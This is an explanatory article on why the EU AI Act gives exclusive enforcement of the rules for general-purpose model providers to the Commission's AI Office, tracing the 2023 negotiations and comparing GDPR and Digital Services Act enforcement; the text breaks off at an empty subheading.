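# Why the EU AI Act gave enforcement against general-purpose model providers to the Commission's AI Office

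## What did the AI Act decide about who enforces its rules on general-purpose models?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It covers products as different as recruitment software and chatbots, and authorities in the 27 member states enforce most of it. The main exception is the set of rules for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can enforce those rules, and it does so through its AI Office.

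Three institutions made the law. The Commission proposes EU legislation and enforces some of it directly. The elected European Parliament and the Council of national ministers amend the proposal until they agree on one text. They usually settle their differences in a trilogue, a negotiation that the Commission joins. The AI Act's trilogue covered, among other things, who should police general-purpose models, and it ended in a political agreement in December 2023. European Sources Online dates Parliament's formal vote to 13 March 2024 and the Council's to 21 May. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

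### Models, systems and providers

The Act has one set of rules for models and another for systems, and enforcement is mostly divided the same way. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, is a model, and nobody can use it until someone adds an interface and other software. If a company in Lyon uses GPT-5 to make a tool that reads job applications and ranks the candidates, that tool is an AI system. The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, so the company has duties concerning the tool, and a French authority checks whether it meets them. OpenAI has separate duties concerning GPT-5, and the Commission enforces those.

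There are two reasons to regulate the model even though someone already checks the tool. First, the Lyon company did not train GPT-5 and cannot look inside it, so to meet its own duties it needs information that only OpenAI has. Second, the European Commission points out in its questions and answers that general-purpose models form the basis for a range of downstream systems, and a flaw in GPT-5 can turn up in every other product that uses it.

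Article 3 of the Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different systems. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release. The current text of the article is in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

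A provider is a person, company or public body that develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. This applies even if the product is free, and wherever the provider is based. OpenAI in San Francisco is a provider just as Mistral in Paris is, although a provider from outside the EU must normally appoint a representative in the EU before placing its model on the market. The Lyon company is a downstream provider, which means it builds a system on a general-purpose model. OpenAI has both roles, since it develops GPT-5 and runs ChatGPT, a system that uses its own models.

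The duties for models come in two tiers:

- Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give downstream providers the information they need, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. (Providers of open-source models escape the first two of these duties unless the model carries systemic risk.)
- Providers of models with systemic risk, the most capable class, must also test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its infrastructure secure.

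"Systemic risk" here means a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, significantly affects the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products that use the model. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative and change the threshold. It therefore decides which companies carry the heavier duties as well as whether they have met them.

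### The bodies around the Commission

A market surveillance authority is a national body that checks products already on its country's market. The arrangement comes from EU product law that predates the AI Act. The Act requires each member state to designate at least one such authority for AI. The authority can demand documents, evaluate systems and impose fines, and it must act independently and impartially.

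The AI Board has one representative from each member state. It advises the Commission and helps national authorities coordinate their work. It can also advise on enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, and the AI Office must consult it before evaluating a model, but the Board has no veto. The AI Office attends the Board's meetings without a vote and serves as its secretariat.

The Commission selects the experts on the scientific panel, who must be independent of every AI provider. The panel gives technical advice and can send the AI Office a qualified alert, a reasoned warning that a particular model may pose a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission then decides whether to use its powers.

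Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, calls the arrangement a hybrid, with national enforcement for AI systems and central enforcement for general-purpose models. Marcelin also reports that researchers consider the national part still dominant. The central part is narrower, but it covers the developers whose models many of the other products depend on.

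### What Article 88 decides

Article 88(1) gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce Chapter V", which contains the Act's rules on general-purpose models (Articles 51 to 56). It also requires the Commission to entrust the implementation of these tasks to the AI Office.

Because the Commission's powers to enforce Chapter V are exclusive, the French authority cannot open its own case against OpenAI under that chapter, even if it comes to suspect, while examining the recruitment tool, that OpenAI has not documented GPT-5 properly. It can ask the Commission to use those powers where that is necessary and proportionate to help with the authority's own work. The exclusivity covers only Chapter V, so the Commission does not take over supervision of the recruitment tool merely because the tool contains a general-purpose model.

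The second sentence of Article 88(1) requires the Commission to entrust the work to the AI Office, but this duty does not limit the Commission's "powers of organisation", meaning its freedom to arrange its own departments. The law therefore makes the Commission responsible for enforcement and leaves it considerable room to decide how to organise the work.

The legislators kept this rule when they amended the Act in July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) restates in its recitals that the Commission has exclusive competence over general-purpose models. It also centralises enforcement further by widening the AI Office's authority over certain AI systems, including those whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the provider of the underlying model.

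### Why "AI Office" means the Commission

The AI Act treats the AI Office as part of the Commission, not as a separate regulator. Article 3(47) defines the Office as a "function" of the Commission and adds that every reference to the AI Office in the Act counts as a reference to the Commission. The Commission therefore holds both the power to evaluate models, which Article 92 gives to the AI Office, and the power to impose fines, which Article 101 gives to the Commission by name.

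The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) places the AI Office inside the Directorate-General for Communication Networks, Content and Technology, the Commission department for digital policy. The office works under that department's annual management plan and follows the Commission's internal processes. It has no legal personality, so it cannot take a binding decision in its own name. Its staff carry out investigations and prepare fines and other formal decisions, but the Commission makes the decisions. A company that wants to contest a fine therefore challenges the Commission's decision before the Court of Justice of the European Union.

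The Commission set up the AI Office after the political agreement of December 2023 but before the Act became law, so that preparations could begin early. The final text of the Act then referred back to the Commission's decision. By contrast, Article 65 of the Act itself establishes the AI Board. The Act gives the AI Office tasks and requires that it have adequate resources, but the Office's place in the administration rests on a decision that the Commission adopted alone and, as it noted at the time, may revise.

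### The official reason

EU laws open with recitals, numbered paragraphs in which the legislators set out their reasons. Recitals do not create duties, but courts use them to interpret the articles that do. The European Commission's *Recital 162* page, an official copy of the text, gives the reason for Article 88 in half a sentence: the Commission should have the powers in order to make the best use of "centralised Union expertise and synergies at Union level".

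This argument is thin, and it assumes that central expertise already exists and should not go to waste. Another recital in the same Act, reproduced on the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu as *Recital 148*, gives the aim as to "build up central expertise at Union level", and the Commission's decision of January 2024 also refers to a need to develop it. A more accurate version would be that few people can evaluate the most advanced models, and that the EU would do better to gather them in one place than to have 27 authorities compete for them. That is a reasonable case, but it is a forecast about recruitment and budgets, and its strength depends on whether the EU gathers those people.

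### When the duties and the powers began

Providers of general-purpose models had to comply with their duties under the Act a year before the Commission could enforce them. Under Article 113, the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, but an exception made Chapter V, which contains those duties, apply from 2 August 2025. The exception did not cover the Commission's powers in Articles 88 to 94, and Article 113 expressly excluded the fines in Article 101 from the earlier date.

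In the year before its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, the Commission could talk to providers but not compel them. The AI Office received information from companies and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them, according to the Commission's question-and-answer page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Officials expect the talks to continue and perhaps intensify, with the formal powers reserved for cases the talks don't resolve. A client note from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), lists those powers as demanding information, getting access to models to evaluate them, ordering providers to correct problems or reduce risks, and imposing fines.

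Under Article 111(3), providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, gets this extra time, but GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, does not. For now, the Commission can enforce the model rules in full only against providers of newer models, which include the most capable ones.

The AI omnibus left these dates unchanged but postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which now apply to recruitment tools from 2 December 2027. The Commission could therefore open a case against OpenAI over GPT-5 sixteen months before the French authority can hold the Lyon company to the high-risk rules.

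### Two choices in one article

Article 88 settles two separate questions, and an argument that resolves one may be irrelevant to the other.

One question was whether to enforce the rules at national or EU level, and the legislators chose the EU level. They could have used the Act's ordinary method and left model providers to national market surveillance authorities. They could also have followed the model of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. Marcelin explains that under that law, national authorities keep the powers but must cooperate on cross-border cases through a "one-stop shop".

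The legislators also had to choose which EU body would enforce the rules. They chose the Commission, a political institution that also proposes laws and promotes European industry. The alternative was an independent EU agency with its own legal personality and management, such as the European Medicines Agency. The official reason in recital 162 is to centralise expertise at EU level. An agency would also have done this, so the recital supports enforcement at EU level but doesn't explain why the legislators chose the Commission over an agency.

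Parliament and Council left the second choice open to review. Article 112, in Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, requires the Commission to evaluate by 2 August 2028 whether the AI Office has sufficient powers and whether it needs more resources. The Commission must also report on the structure of enforcement, including the possible need for an EU agency, by 2 August 2029, and assess the same question again by 2 August 2031.

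## How did the 2023 negotiations arrive at the Commission?

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models, so it gave the Commission no exclusive power over their providers. The question of who should enforce such rules arose in 2023, after ChatGPT had led legislators to consider them. Spain held the Council Presidency in the second half of that year, so it chaired the Council and negotiated on its behalf. It proposed an enforcer inside the Commission in October, and by 28 November it had drafted an enforcement chapter close to the one now in force.

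### The positions of 2021 and 2022

The Commission's 2021 proposal treated AI much like other regulated products. It applied the EU's existing market surveillance regulation to AI systems, which left national authorities to check them, and added a European Artificial Intelligence Board to coordinate those authorities. The developer of an underlying model appeared only as a supplier. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) points to a recital that asked suppliers, including those of "pre-trained models", to cooperate with the companies building AI systems and with the authorities. The proposal gave them no other duties. According to Kutterer, the Commission mostly had narrow models in mind, such as image classifiers, and expected companies to get the information they needed from their suppliers. Under that text, the Lyon company would have had to persuade OpenAI to hand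 over its documentation, and no authority could have fined OpenAI for documenting a model badly.

In the Council, Slovenia's Presidency explicitly excluded general-purpose AI from the law in late 2021, and France's put it back in 2022 with a separate set of provisions. The Council settled its position on 6 December 2022, under the Czech Presidency and days after the launch of ChatGPT. It extended some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems but left the details to an implementing act, which is secondary legislation that the Commission would adopt later. A provider could avoid the requirements by ruling out high-risk uses in its terms. The Commission would have written some of the rules, and national authorities would have enforced them.

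A year before the governments accepted exclusive Commission powers over models, the Council also weakened the Commission's role on the Board, which coordinated everything else. The 2021 proposal had made the Commission chair of the Board. In the Council's version, a member state's representative chaired it and the Commission attended without a vote.

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, and the first trilogue meeting took place the same day. Parliament went further than the Council by proposing duties for foundation models that would apply before anyone built a model into a product. Its lead negotiators had earlier floated a new office with its own legal basis, funding and staff, as Competition Policy International's *EU Looks To Create AI Definition & Data Act Amendments* reported.

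### The October note

The best evidence for the months that followed is a series of notes from the Spanish Presidency to the member states' ambassadors, all titled *Preparation for the trilogue* (Council of the European Union, 2023). The note of 25 September still lists governance and foundation models among the "higher-level political issues" to settle later.

Three weeks later, the Presidency set out possible compromises on foundation models in an annex to the Council of the European Union's note of 17 October. One was to enforce the new rules at EU level through an "AI Office", because the Presidency thought the complexity and capability of these models made it important to centralise expertise. The Office would collect complaints from citizens, request documents, organise compliance checks, investigate after alerts and, as a last resort, suspend a model.

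The proposed Office would have been a more active regulator than the one in the final Act. For the most capable models, it would have organised regular checks by independent auditors and vetted the outside experts who carried out "red-teaming" (deliberate attempts to make a model fail or misbehave). It would also have covered widely used general-purpose systems as well as models, with suggested thresholds of 10,000 business users or 45 million end users.

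The Presidency wanted the Office "administratively hosted within the Commission" but presented to the public as a self-standing organisation. It gave the example of the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, a part of the Commission that helps enforce the EU's rules for large online platforms. The arguments for this location were that the Office could draw on the Commission's existing staff and structures, and that the EU would avoid the cost of setting up a new body. Levies on the providers of the most capable models and the most widely used systems could pay for extra staff.

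The negotiators discussed these ideas at the trilogue of 24 October without settling them. They agreed that day on how to classify high-risk systems, but the Council of the European Union's note of 24 November records no agreement on foundation models or governance. They seemed to be converging on the model rules, though. According to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk*, a tiered approach looked likely, with stricter duties for the most powerful models, and Parliament had dropped its plan to apply the same rules to all of them.

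### Bletchley Park and the Spanish plan

On 2 November Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the Commission, spoke at the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. In *Remarks of President von der Leyen* (2023), she was mostly tentative about a European AI Office, saying that it "could" oversee the most advanced models and "could" contribute to standards and testing. She was firmer about enforcement, saying that the Office "would enforce the common rules in all 27 Member States" for those models.

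The October note had set out the idea sixteen days before this speech, and in more detail. Von der Leyen's version was also narrower than the Presidency's, since she mentioned enforcement only for the most advanced models. She left open whether the Office would sit inside the Commission. The speech's main effect was probably political, because the head of the institution that stood to gain the power had endorsed central enforcement in front of foreign governments while the negotiators in Brussels were still undecided.

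The Spanish Presidency circulated a fuller governance plan on 7 November. Akin's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), a law firm's summary, reports that under the plan, the Commission would have exclusive powers to investigate and enforce certain duties on foundation models, on its own initiative or after a complaint. It could demand access to a model, order a provider to comply, and impose sanctions. Digital Watch's *EU Council's Spanish presidency proposes governance framework for AI foundation models* adds that the Commission could delegate audits to independent auditors or vetted red-teamers, and that the plan did not specify the penalties.

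The October note proposed EU-level enforcement but did not rule out a parallel role for national authorities. The November plan ruled it out by making the powers exclusive. In October the Presidency had listed enforcement powers as tasks of the Office. Three weeks later, it assigned them to the Commission, with the Office helping to exercise them. The October text was only an outline, so this change may reflect more careful drafting, but the new version became law.

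### A code with little to enforce

France, Germany and Italy, the three largest member states, raised the next objection, which concerned the rules more than the choice of enforcer. On 18 November they circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for foundation models. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, they wanted a code of conduct instead, under which companies would publish technical data sheets on their models, with the results of bias studies and the intended uses. Sanctions could follow only after repeated breaches of the code.

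That would have left an enforcer with very little to do. It could have checked whether OpenAI had published a data sheet and perhaps whether the sheet was complete. If there was no sheet, it could have recorded a breach and waited for another. The Act would have contained no duty to assess or reduce a model's risks, so nobody could have brought a case against a provider for failing to do so.

Yet in their paper, the three governments proposed a European body to take charge of AI governance and draw up guidelines, and they did not ask for national enforcement. The most powerful opponents of the Spanish plan therefore accepted some role for an EU body, which may help to explain why there was much less public argument about who would enforce the rules than about the rules themselves.

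Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported on 21 November that the Council was unlikely to find a qualified majority for binding rules, and that Parliament's negotiators refused to drop them. The Commission proposed a compromise text. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), a law firm's account written that month, says the text kept the tiers, weakened the rules overall and became the basis for further talks. So the Commission, which was about to receive the enforcement powers, was also drafting the rules it would enforce.

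Parliament's position on enforcement is harder to determine. Its members discussed governance on 21 November, and IAPP's *European Parliament tackles governance angle of proposed AI Act* (2023), a short summary of press reporting, describes a compromise in which an AI Office would oversee enforcement while member states carried out its tasks, which sounds like a network of national authorities with an office at the centre. But after a technical meeting on 27 November, Agence Europe's *'AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reported that Parliament was considering letting the Office itself examine technical documentation and evaluate models. The two accounts are compatible if the first concerned the whole Act and the second only foundation models, but neither makes this clear.

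At the meeting on 27 November, the Presidency told Parliament's negotiators that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct. The next day it sent the ambassadors a text with binding duties and a full enforcement chapter. The most likely explanation is that it could not offer Parliament more until the ambassadors gave it a new mandate, and that the new text was its request for one.

### The note of 28 November

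The Council of the European Union's 30-page note of 28 November, numbered 16097/23, contains the earliest published draft of what became Article 88. In it, the Presidency makes its case for central enforcement in a couple of sentences. It says that if the member states accepted rules for general-purpose models, national market surveillance would continue to apply to AI systems, but the model rules "would require a new more centralised system of oversight and enforcement".

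In October the Presidency had already written that the new rules "require" a new system of oversight, but it had called centralisation only "important" and "most appropriate", citing the complexity of the models. By late November it had made centralisation part of the requirement and removed the sentence about complexity. Neither version explains why national authorities could not do the job. The closest to a justification is a draft recital later in the same note, which refers to the need to "build up central expertise at Union level", a phrase that remains in the final Act.

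The Presidency gave one reason for placing the Office inside the Commission, "the most effective use of resources". The levies from October and the idea of a self-standing organisation had disappeared. According to the draft recital, the Commission "has established" the Office by a decision whose date was left blank. No such decision existed yet, so the drafters evidently expected the Commission to create the Office on its own before the Act became law.

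#### What the member states received

In return, the Presidency offered the governments continued control over AI systems. It promised to preserve the national market surveillance system, which it called "well-functioning" although no authority had yet enforced any rule of the AI Act. Each member state would also stay free to decide how many authorities to appoint, and the draft already let those authorities ask the Commission to act against a model provider.

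The AI Board would also gain the task of advising on enforcement of the model rules. It would keep the composition the Council had chosen in 2022, including a chair from a member state. If the scientific panel sent a qualified alert about a model, the Commission would have to inform the Board before acting on it, and the Board could give an opinion. The text already included a duty to consult the Board before an evaluation. None of this would let member states start or stop a case.

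The member states had more influence over the procedural rules that the Commission would adopt later. The Presidency intended to insist on implementing acts, which a committee of member-state representatives votes on before the Commission can adopt them. Parliament preferred delegated acts, which need no such vote, although Parliament or the Council can object after the Commission adopts them. The note lists six disputed cases, including the procedure for fines and the computing threshold for models with systemic risk. Each side won some of them. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, as Kutterer reports, but it had to submit the rules on evaluations and fines to the committee. The 2026 implementing regulation containing those rules, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, records that the committee gave its opinion.

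#### What the Presidency asked

The Presidency asked the governments whether they "would be open to accept the new governance architecture proposal", which combined the Office, the stronger Board and the exclusive powers. It never asked them separately whether the Commission should be the enforcer. For details of the proposal, it referred them to Annex III, although the governance text is in Annex II. It also asked whether each country could name one of its market surveillance authorities as a single contact point for the EU.

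The ambassadors were due to discuss the package on 1 December, three days after the date of the note. That left little time to study a new enforcement chapter, but they had seen the outline in October, and the Presidency had consulted national officials in meetings and by questionnaire between 9 and 23 November.

### The deal of 8 December

The final trilogue began on the afternoon of 6 December and lasted more than 37 hours over three days. The negotiators settled the model rules in the first session, which lasted 22 hours. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* reported, while the talks were still under way, that the result was close to the Commission's compromise and that codes would complement binding rules instead of replacing them. The negotiators had also reached a provisional agreement on the AI Office, which would come under the Commission and might have its own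 budget line. They spent the last day mainly on bans and police use of facial recognition.

Press accounts of the Office's composition were confused. The same article describes the Office as made up of national authorities, and Agence Europe's report on the final deal describes it as made up of member-state representatives, but those descriptions fit the Board. Kutterer, who worked from a leaked Presidency text of 7 December, puts the Office within the Commission and the member states on a separate Board, as do the November draft and the final Act.

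Kutterer's summary of the deal lists the Office's tasks as overseeing the most advanced models, "fostering standards and testing practices" and enforcing "the common rules in all member states". Von der Leyen had used almost the same words at Bletchley Park five weeks earlier. Her speech may not have produced the plan, but its language seems to have carried over into descriptions of the result.

The evidence for why the negotiators chose the Commission is mainly the Presidency's stated reasons, which were expertise, existing resources and cost. These may well have been the real reasons, and they appear consistently from October onwards. But the Presidency wrote its notes to win a mandate, and they do not record how individual governments answered. Kutterer notes that the Commission's compromise text was not public, so it is unclear whether the Commission asked for the powers there or received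 them on Spain's initiative. Governments might also have conceded central enforcement in exchange for their police exceptions, but no published document confirms this. Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach prevailed on models and the Council's on security, which would be consistent with such a trade. However, the Council's own Presidency had proposed central enforcement in October, so the governments may not have regarded it as a concession.

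The pressure from France, Germany and Italy is easier to trace in the drafts. The regular audits and compulsory outside red-teaming proposed in October had been dropped by 28 November. Instead, the Office could evaluate a model if the provider's information was insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. Citizens had also lost the proposed right to complain to the Office, while companies that built on the model kept it. The plan for a central enforcer remained through November, but the enforcer would do less on its own initiative. The published drafts do not show who asked for each cut, and some cuts may have come from the Commission's compromise.

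### From the November draft to the final articles

The enforcement chapter in the November note has seven articles, labelled A to G, which correspond to Articles 88 to 93 and 101 of the Act. Much of the wording is identical. Draft Article A already gave the Commission exclusive powers, required it to entrust the work to the Office and preserved its powers of organisation. The table compares the draft with the Act as adopted in 2024.

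| Subject | Draft of 28 November 2023 | Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who enforces | The Commission, exclusively (A) | The same, with two added reservations (Article 88) |
| Complaints | From system providers that have a contract with the model provider (B) | From "downstream providers" (Article 89) |
| Qualified alerts | From the scientific panel (C) | Almost unchanged (Article 90) |
| Requests for information | For documents and any further information needed to check compliance (D) | Almost unchanged (Article 91) |
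| Evaluations | "Ex-post evaluations", with access through an API or other remote tools (E) | "Evaluations", with access that can include source code (Article 92) |
| Orders | Withdrawal or recall as a form of risk reduction after an evaluation (F) | Withdrawal or recall as a separate type of order (Article 93) |
| Procedural rights | A hearing before a fine (G) | The same, plus a general article on procedural rights (Article 94) |
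| Maximum fine | [X]% of worldwide annual turnover (G) | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101) |

The drafters had not decided whether to call the enforcer the Commission or the AI Office, and the draft gives most of the powers to the "[Commission/AI Office]". The final Act still uses both names, but its definition of the AI Office removes the legal difference between them. Springlex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* inserts that definition into the text.

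activeMind.legal's *Article 88* reproduces the article's text, including its two reservations. The first requires the Commission to take account of the procedural guarantees in Article 94. The second protects the division of competences between the member states and the EU under the treaties. This gives national governments some reassurance, but it can hardly limit the Commission's exclusive powers much, because the same paragraph grants them.

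The change to the complaint rules is smaller than it looks. Springlex's *Article 89 Monitoring actions* (2024) does not require a contract between the complaining company and the model provider, but the Act's definition of a downstream provider covers companies that use another firm's model "based on contractual relations". The November draft had left that definition as a placeholder.

The changes to evaluations matter more. The draft would have given the Commission access to models through an application programming interface (API) or some other remote means. An API lets an outsider send questions to a model and read the answers without seeing how the software works. Article 92 now expressly mentions source code. It is unclear when source code entered the negotiations. The Presidency's list of open topics of 24 November includes an item called "Access to source code", but this may refer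 to high-risk systems, because the 2021 proposal already let national authorities see their source code.

"Ex-post" means after the event, here after a provider has put its model on the market. If the word had stayed in Article 92, OpenAI could have argued that any evaluation before release was unlawful. The legislators removed the word and with it that argument, although the Act does not require an evaluation before release. They also made withdrawal orders less dependent on evaluations. Under the draft, the Commission could have a model withdrawn only to reduce a risk that an evaluation had found. Article 93 lists withdrawal separately and, read literally, does not require an evaluation first.

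Providers also gained procedural rights. The draft gave them a hearing before a fine but had no general article on their rights, although one cross-reference points to a missing Article H. Article 94 applies a rule from EU product law that requires an authority to give reasons for its measures and normally to hear the company before it acts. Providers therefore have these rights against an order to change or withdraw a model as well as against a fine.

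The most obvious gap in the draft was the size of the fine, given only as "[X]%", with no fixed amount in euros as an alternative ceiling. Fines could also begin only "[one year]" after the necessary implementing acts, which the Commission itself had to adopt. The legislators replaced this delay with a fixed date, 2 August 2026. The Commission adopted its implementing regulation on fines only in 2026, so under the November draft it could not have fined a model provider before 2027.

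## Why not leave enforcement to national authorities?

The Spanish Presidency told the member states that rules for general-purpose models needed central enforcement, but it never explained what would go wrong without it. The EU already had a procedure for national authorities to deal with risky products, and Article 79 of the AI Act applies a version of it to AI systems. The legislators could have extended that procedure to models. A hypothetical case shows where it would have worked and where it would not.

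### A faulty model under ordinary market surveillance

Suppose a company in Seattle offers one model in all 27 member states and has no establishment in the EU. French, like most languages on the continent, uses a comma as the decimal mark, and the model sometimes reads "2,5 mg" as 25 mg when people ask it about medicines in French. A hospital in Paris notices and tells the French market surveillance authority.

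If enforcement were left to national authorities, any of the 27 could take a case against the provider of a general-purpose model that is on the market across the EU. Each market surveillance authority covers the territory of its own member state, according to the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 81*. A provider based outside the EU would need a representative in a member state, such as Ireland, but that would not put the Irish authority in charge.

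The French authority would test the model and, if it found a breach, order the company to correct the fault or withdraw the model. The European Commission's *Article 79* page summarises the next steps. If the problem went beyond France, the authority would inform the Commission and the other member states. If the company did nothing, the authority would provisionally restrict or ban the model in France and notify the others, who would have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerned a practice that the Act bans outright. If nobody objected, the French measure would count as justified, and the other countries would have to restrict the model too.

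Now suppose the Irish authority tests the model in English, cannot reproduce the fault because English uses a decimal point, and objects. The Commission would then consult France and the company. According to the text on ai-act-law.eu, it would have six months from the French notification to decide whether the ban was justified. If it was, every member state would have to act against the model. Otherwise, France would have to lift the ban.

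If the French tests took four months, the whole case could last ten. For the last six months, the model would be illegal in France and legal in Italy, where people also write "2,5 mg". A software company in Lyon that had built a product on the model would have to replace it for its French customers, while a competitor in Milan kept selling in Italy. The Seattle company might also release a new version in the meantime, and the authorities would then have to check whether it had the same fault.

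Spain could open its own case at any point. Article 79 requires the other authorities to report any measures they have taken and anything more they know about the breach, but it does not require them to wait for France. The company could therefore receive several demands for the same documents, with different deadlines.

This procedure has some advantages. Any of the 27 national authorities can start a case, a measure extends across the EU if nobody objects, and six months is fairly quick for a legal dispute. Its main defect for general-purpose models is the duplicated work. It also leaves the Commission to decide disputed cases it hasn't investigated itself. If the hardest cases will reach the Commission anyway, that is an argument for letting it start them.

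### ChatGPT and the data protection authorities

In 2023, the Italian data protection authority and several others opened their own investigations into ChatGPT under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The law firm William Fry says the GDPR's "one-stop shop" did not apply because OpenAI then had no establishment in the EU. The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT* reports that each authority could investigate independently.

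The one-stop shop gives each cross-border case a lead authority. If a company has its main EU establishment in Ireland, the Irish authority leads. It investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which can object. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute with a binding decision.

Because OpenAI had no lead authority, the Board set up a task force to exchange information and find a common approach. The task force drew up a joint list of questions and published a preliminary report, but the national investigations stayed separate. On 15 February 2024 OpenAI established an Irish company, and the Irish authority became its lead for cross-border cases. OpenAI had in effect chosen its main regulator by choosing where to open an office. Several of the older national investigations were still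 open when William Fry wrote about them later that year.

A lead authority does not prevent disputes, as the WhatsApp case shows. Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry into WhatsApp's transparency towards its users in December 2018. Two years later it sent the other authorities a draft decision that suggested a fine of €30 million to €50 million. Eight of them objected to the draft. The Board settled the dispute in July 2021 and told the Irish authority to increase the fine, which it set at €225 million that September.

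The case took almost 33 months, about nine of which were due to disagreement between authorities. Ireland spent the other two years on its own investigation, which a central regulator would also have needed to do. This is only one case, but it suggests that centralisation would remove only part of the delay. The objections were also useful, because without them the fine would probably have been much smaller.

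Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, blames fragmentation for slow enforcement under the GDPR and adds that critics have called some national authorities under-resourced and inconsistent. Marcelin notes that the EU has new procedural rules for cross-border cases, so legislators evidently saw a problem too. But they chose to repair the national system for data protection rather than replace it with a central one.

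### The Digital Services Act

The closest precedent for Article 88 is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission designates the platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU population visit each month and enforces the law against them, according to the legal blog EU Law Analysis (2026). Their extra duties began to apply in August 2023, so there are now more than three years of central enforcement to examine.

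The European Commission's list of cases, updated on 6 November 2026, includes formal proceedings against twelve companies. Three of them had received fines totalling €870 million. The table gives the length of those cases and of two others.

| Company | Proceedings opened | Result by 3 December 2026 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 18 December 2023 | €120 million fine on 5 December 2025 | Just under 24 months |
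| AliExpress | 14 March 2024 | Binding commitments on 18 June 2025; €550 million fine on 20 July 2026 | 28 months |
| TikTok (TikTok Lite) | 22 April 2024 | Binding commitments on 5 August 2024 | 3½ months |
| Meta | 30 April 2024 | Several sets of preliminary findings; no fine | 31 months so far |
| Temu | 31 October 2024 | €200 million fine on 28 May 2026 | 19 months |

*EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the AliExpress fine is the largest so far under the law.

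Meta's case could last much longer. On 3 December, the European Commission announced new findings about scam advertisements in proceedings it had opened in April 2024 (press release, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta can still inspect the file and reply before any decision. On 30 November, the Commission accepted Meta's commitments on handling users' complaints (EUbusiness, *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content*, 2026).

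A case can also continue after a fine. X has challenged its fine before the EU's General Court, alleging procedural flaws and bias, according to *European Commission fines Temu €200 million under the DSA* by the law firm Slaughter and May.

These cases were not clearly faster than the WhatsApp case. The three fines came 19 to 28 months after proceedings opened, and the first came 27 months after the duties began to apply. At the same pace, the Commission would first fine a general-purpose model provider in late 2028.

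The TikTok Lite case is the best evidence that a central regulator can move quickly. On 22 April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings over the app's rewards scheme and said it intended to impose interim measures. Within two days, TikTok had decided to suspend the scheme, and by August the Commission had made the company's commitments binding. The Commission did not need to persuade other authorities to join in, and the result applied throughout the EU. A threat from one national authority might have led TikTok to suspend the scheme in only one country.

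Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission must consult a board of national regulators on its findings, but it does not have to negotiate fines with them. This precedent therefore supports central enforcement as a way to get one decision for the whole EU. It gives less support to the claim that central enforcement is quick.

Even this comparison may be too favourable to the AI Office. Christoph points out that the Commission's platform team had a larger staff and years of experience from competition law. Christoph also thinks the early cases mattered before any fines, because platforms began taking the law more seriously once they saw the Commission demand information and publish preliminary findings.

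### The arguments for a central supervisor

The most convincing argument against national enforcement is that there are few providers and each sells the same model everywhere. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, report that 24 model providers have signed the code of practice, fewer than the number of member states. Meta and other providers have not signed, but even counting them, a national authority would have few cases of its own. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 is the same in Portugal as in Finland, so 27 authorities reading it would mostly repeat one another's work. A model can behave differently in different languages, as with the decimal comma, but one supervisor can test for this if it employs people who speak the languages.

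This argument depends on the nature of the product, so it holds even if the Commission turns out to be a mediocre regulator. The argument about scarce expertise is weaker. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that Brussels and the member states are hiring at the same time and competing for the same people. National authorities have to supervise AI systems, and a German draft law planned 100 posts for the national authority alone. Central enforcement spares them from hiring specialists in testing frontier models, but they still need many of the same skills.

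One body can also supply the expertise while another has the power to punish. The European Commission lists developing tools, methods and benchmarks for evaluating models among the AI Office's tasks. The Office could have lent these to national authorities, along with its experts. National bodies can also have capable teams of their own. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute, a national body, has priority access to the country's supercomputers. France or Germany could perhaps have hosted a similar team.

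#### The weight of very large companies

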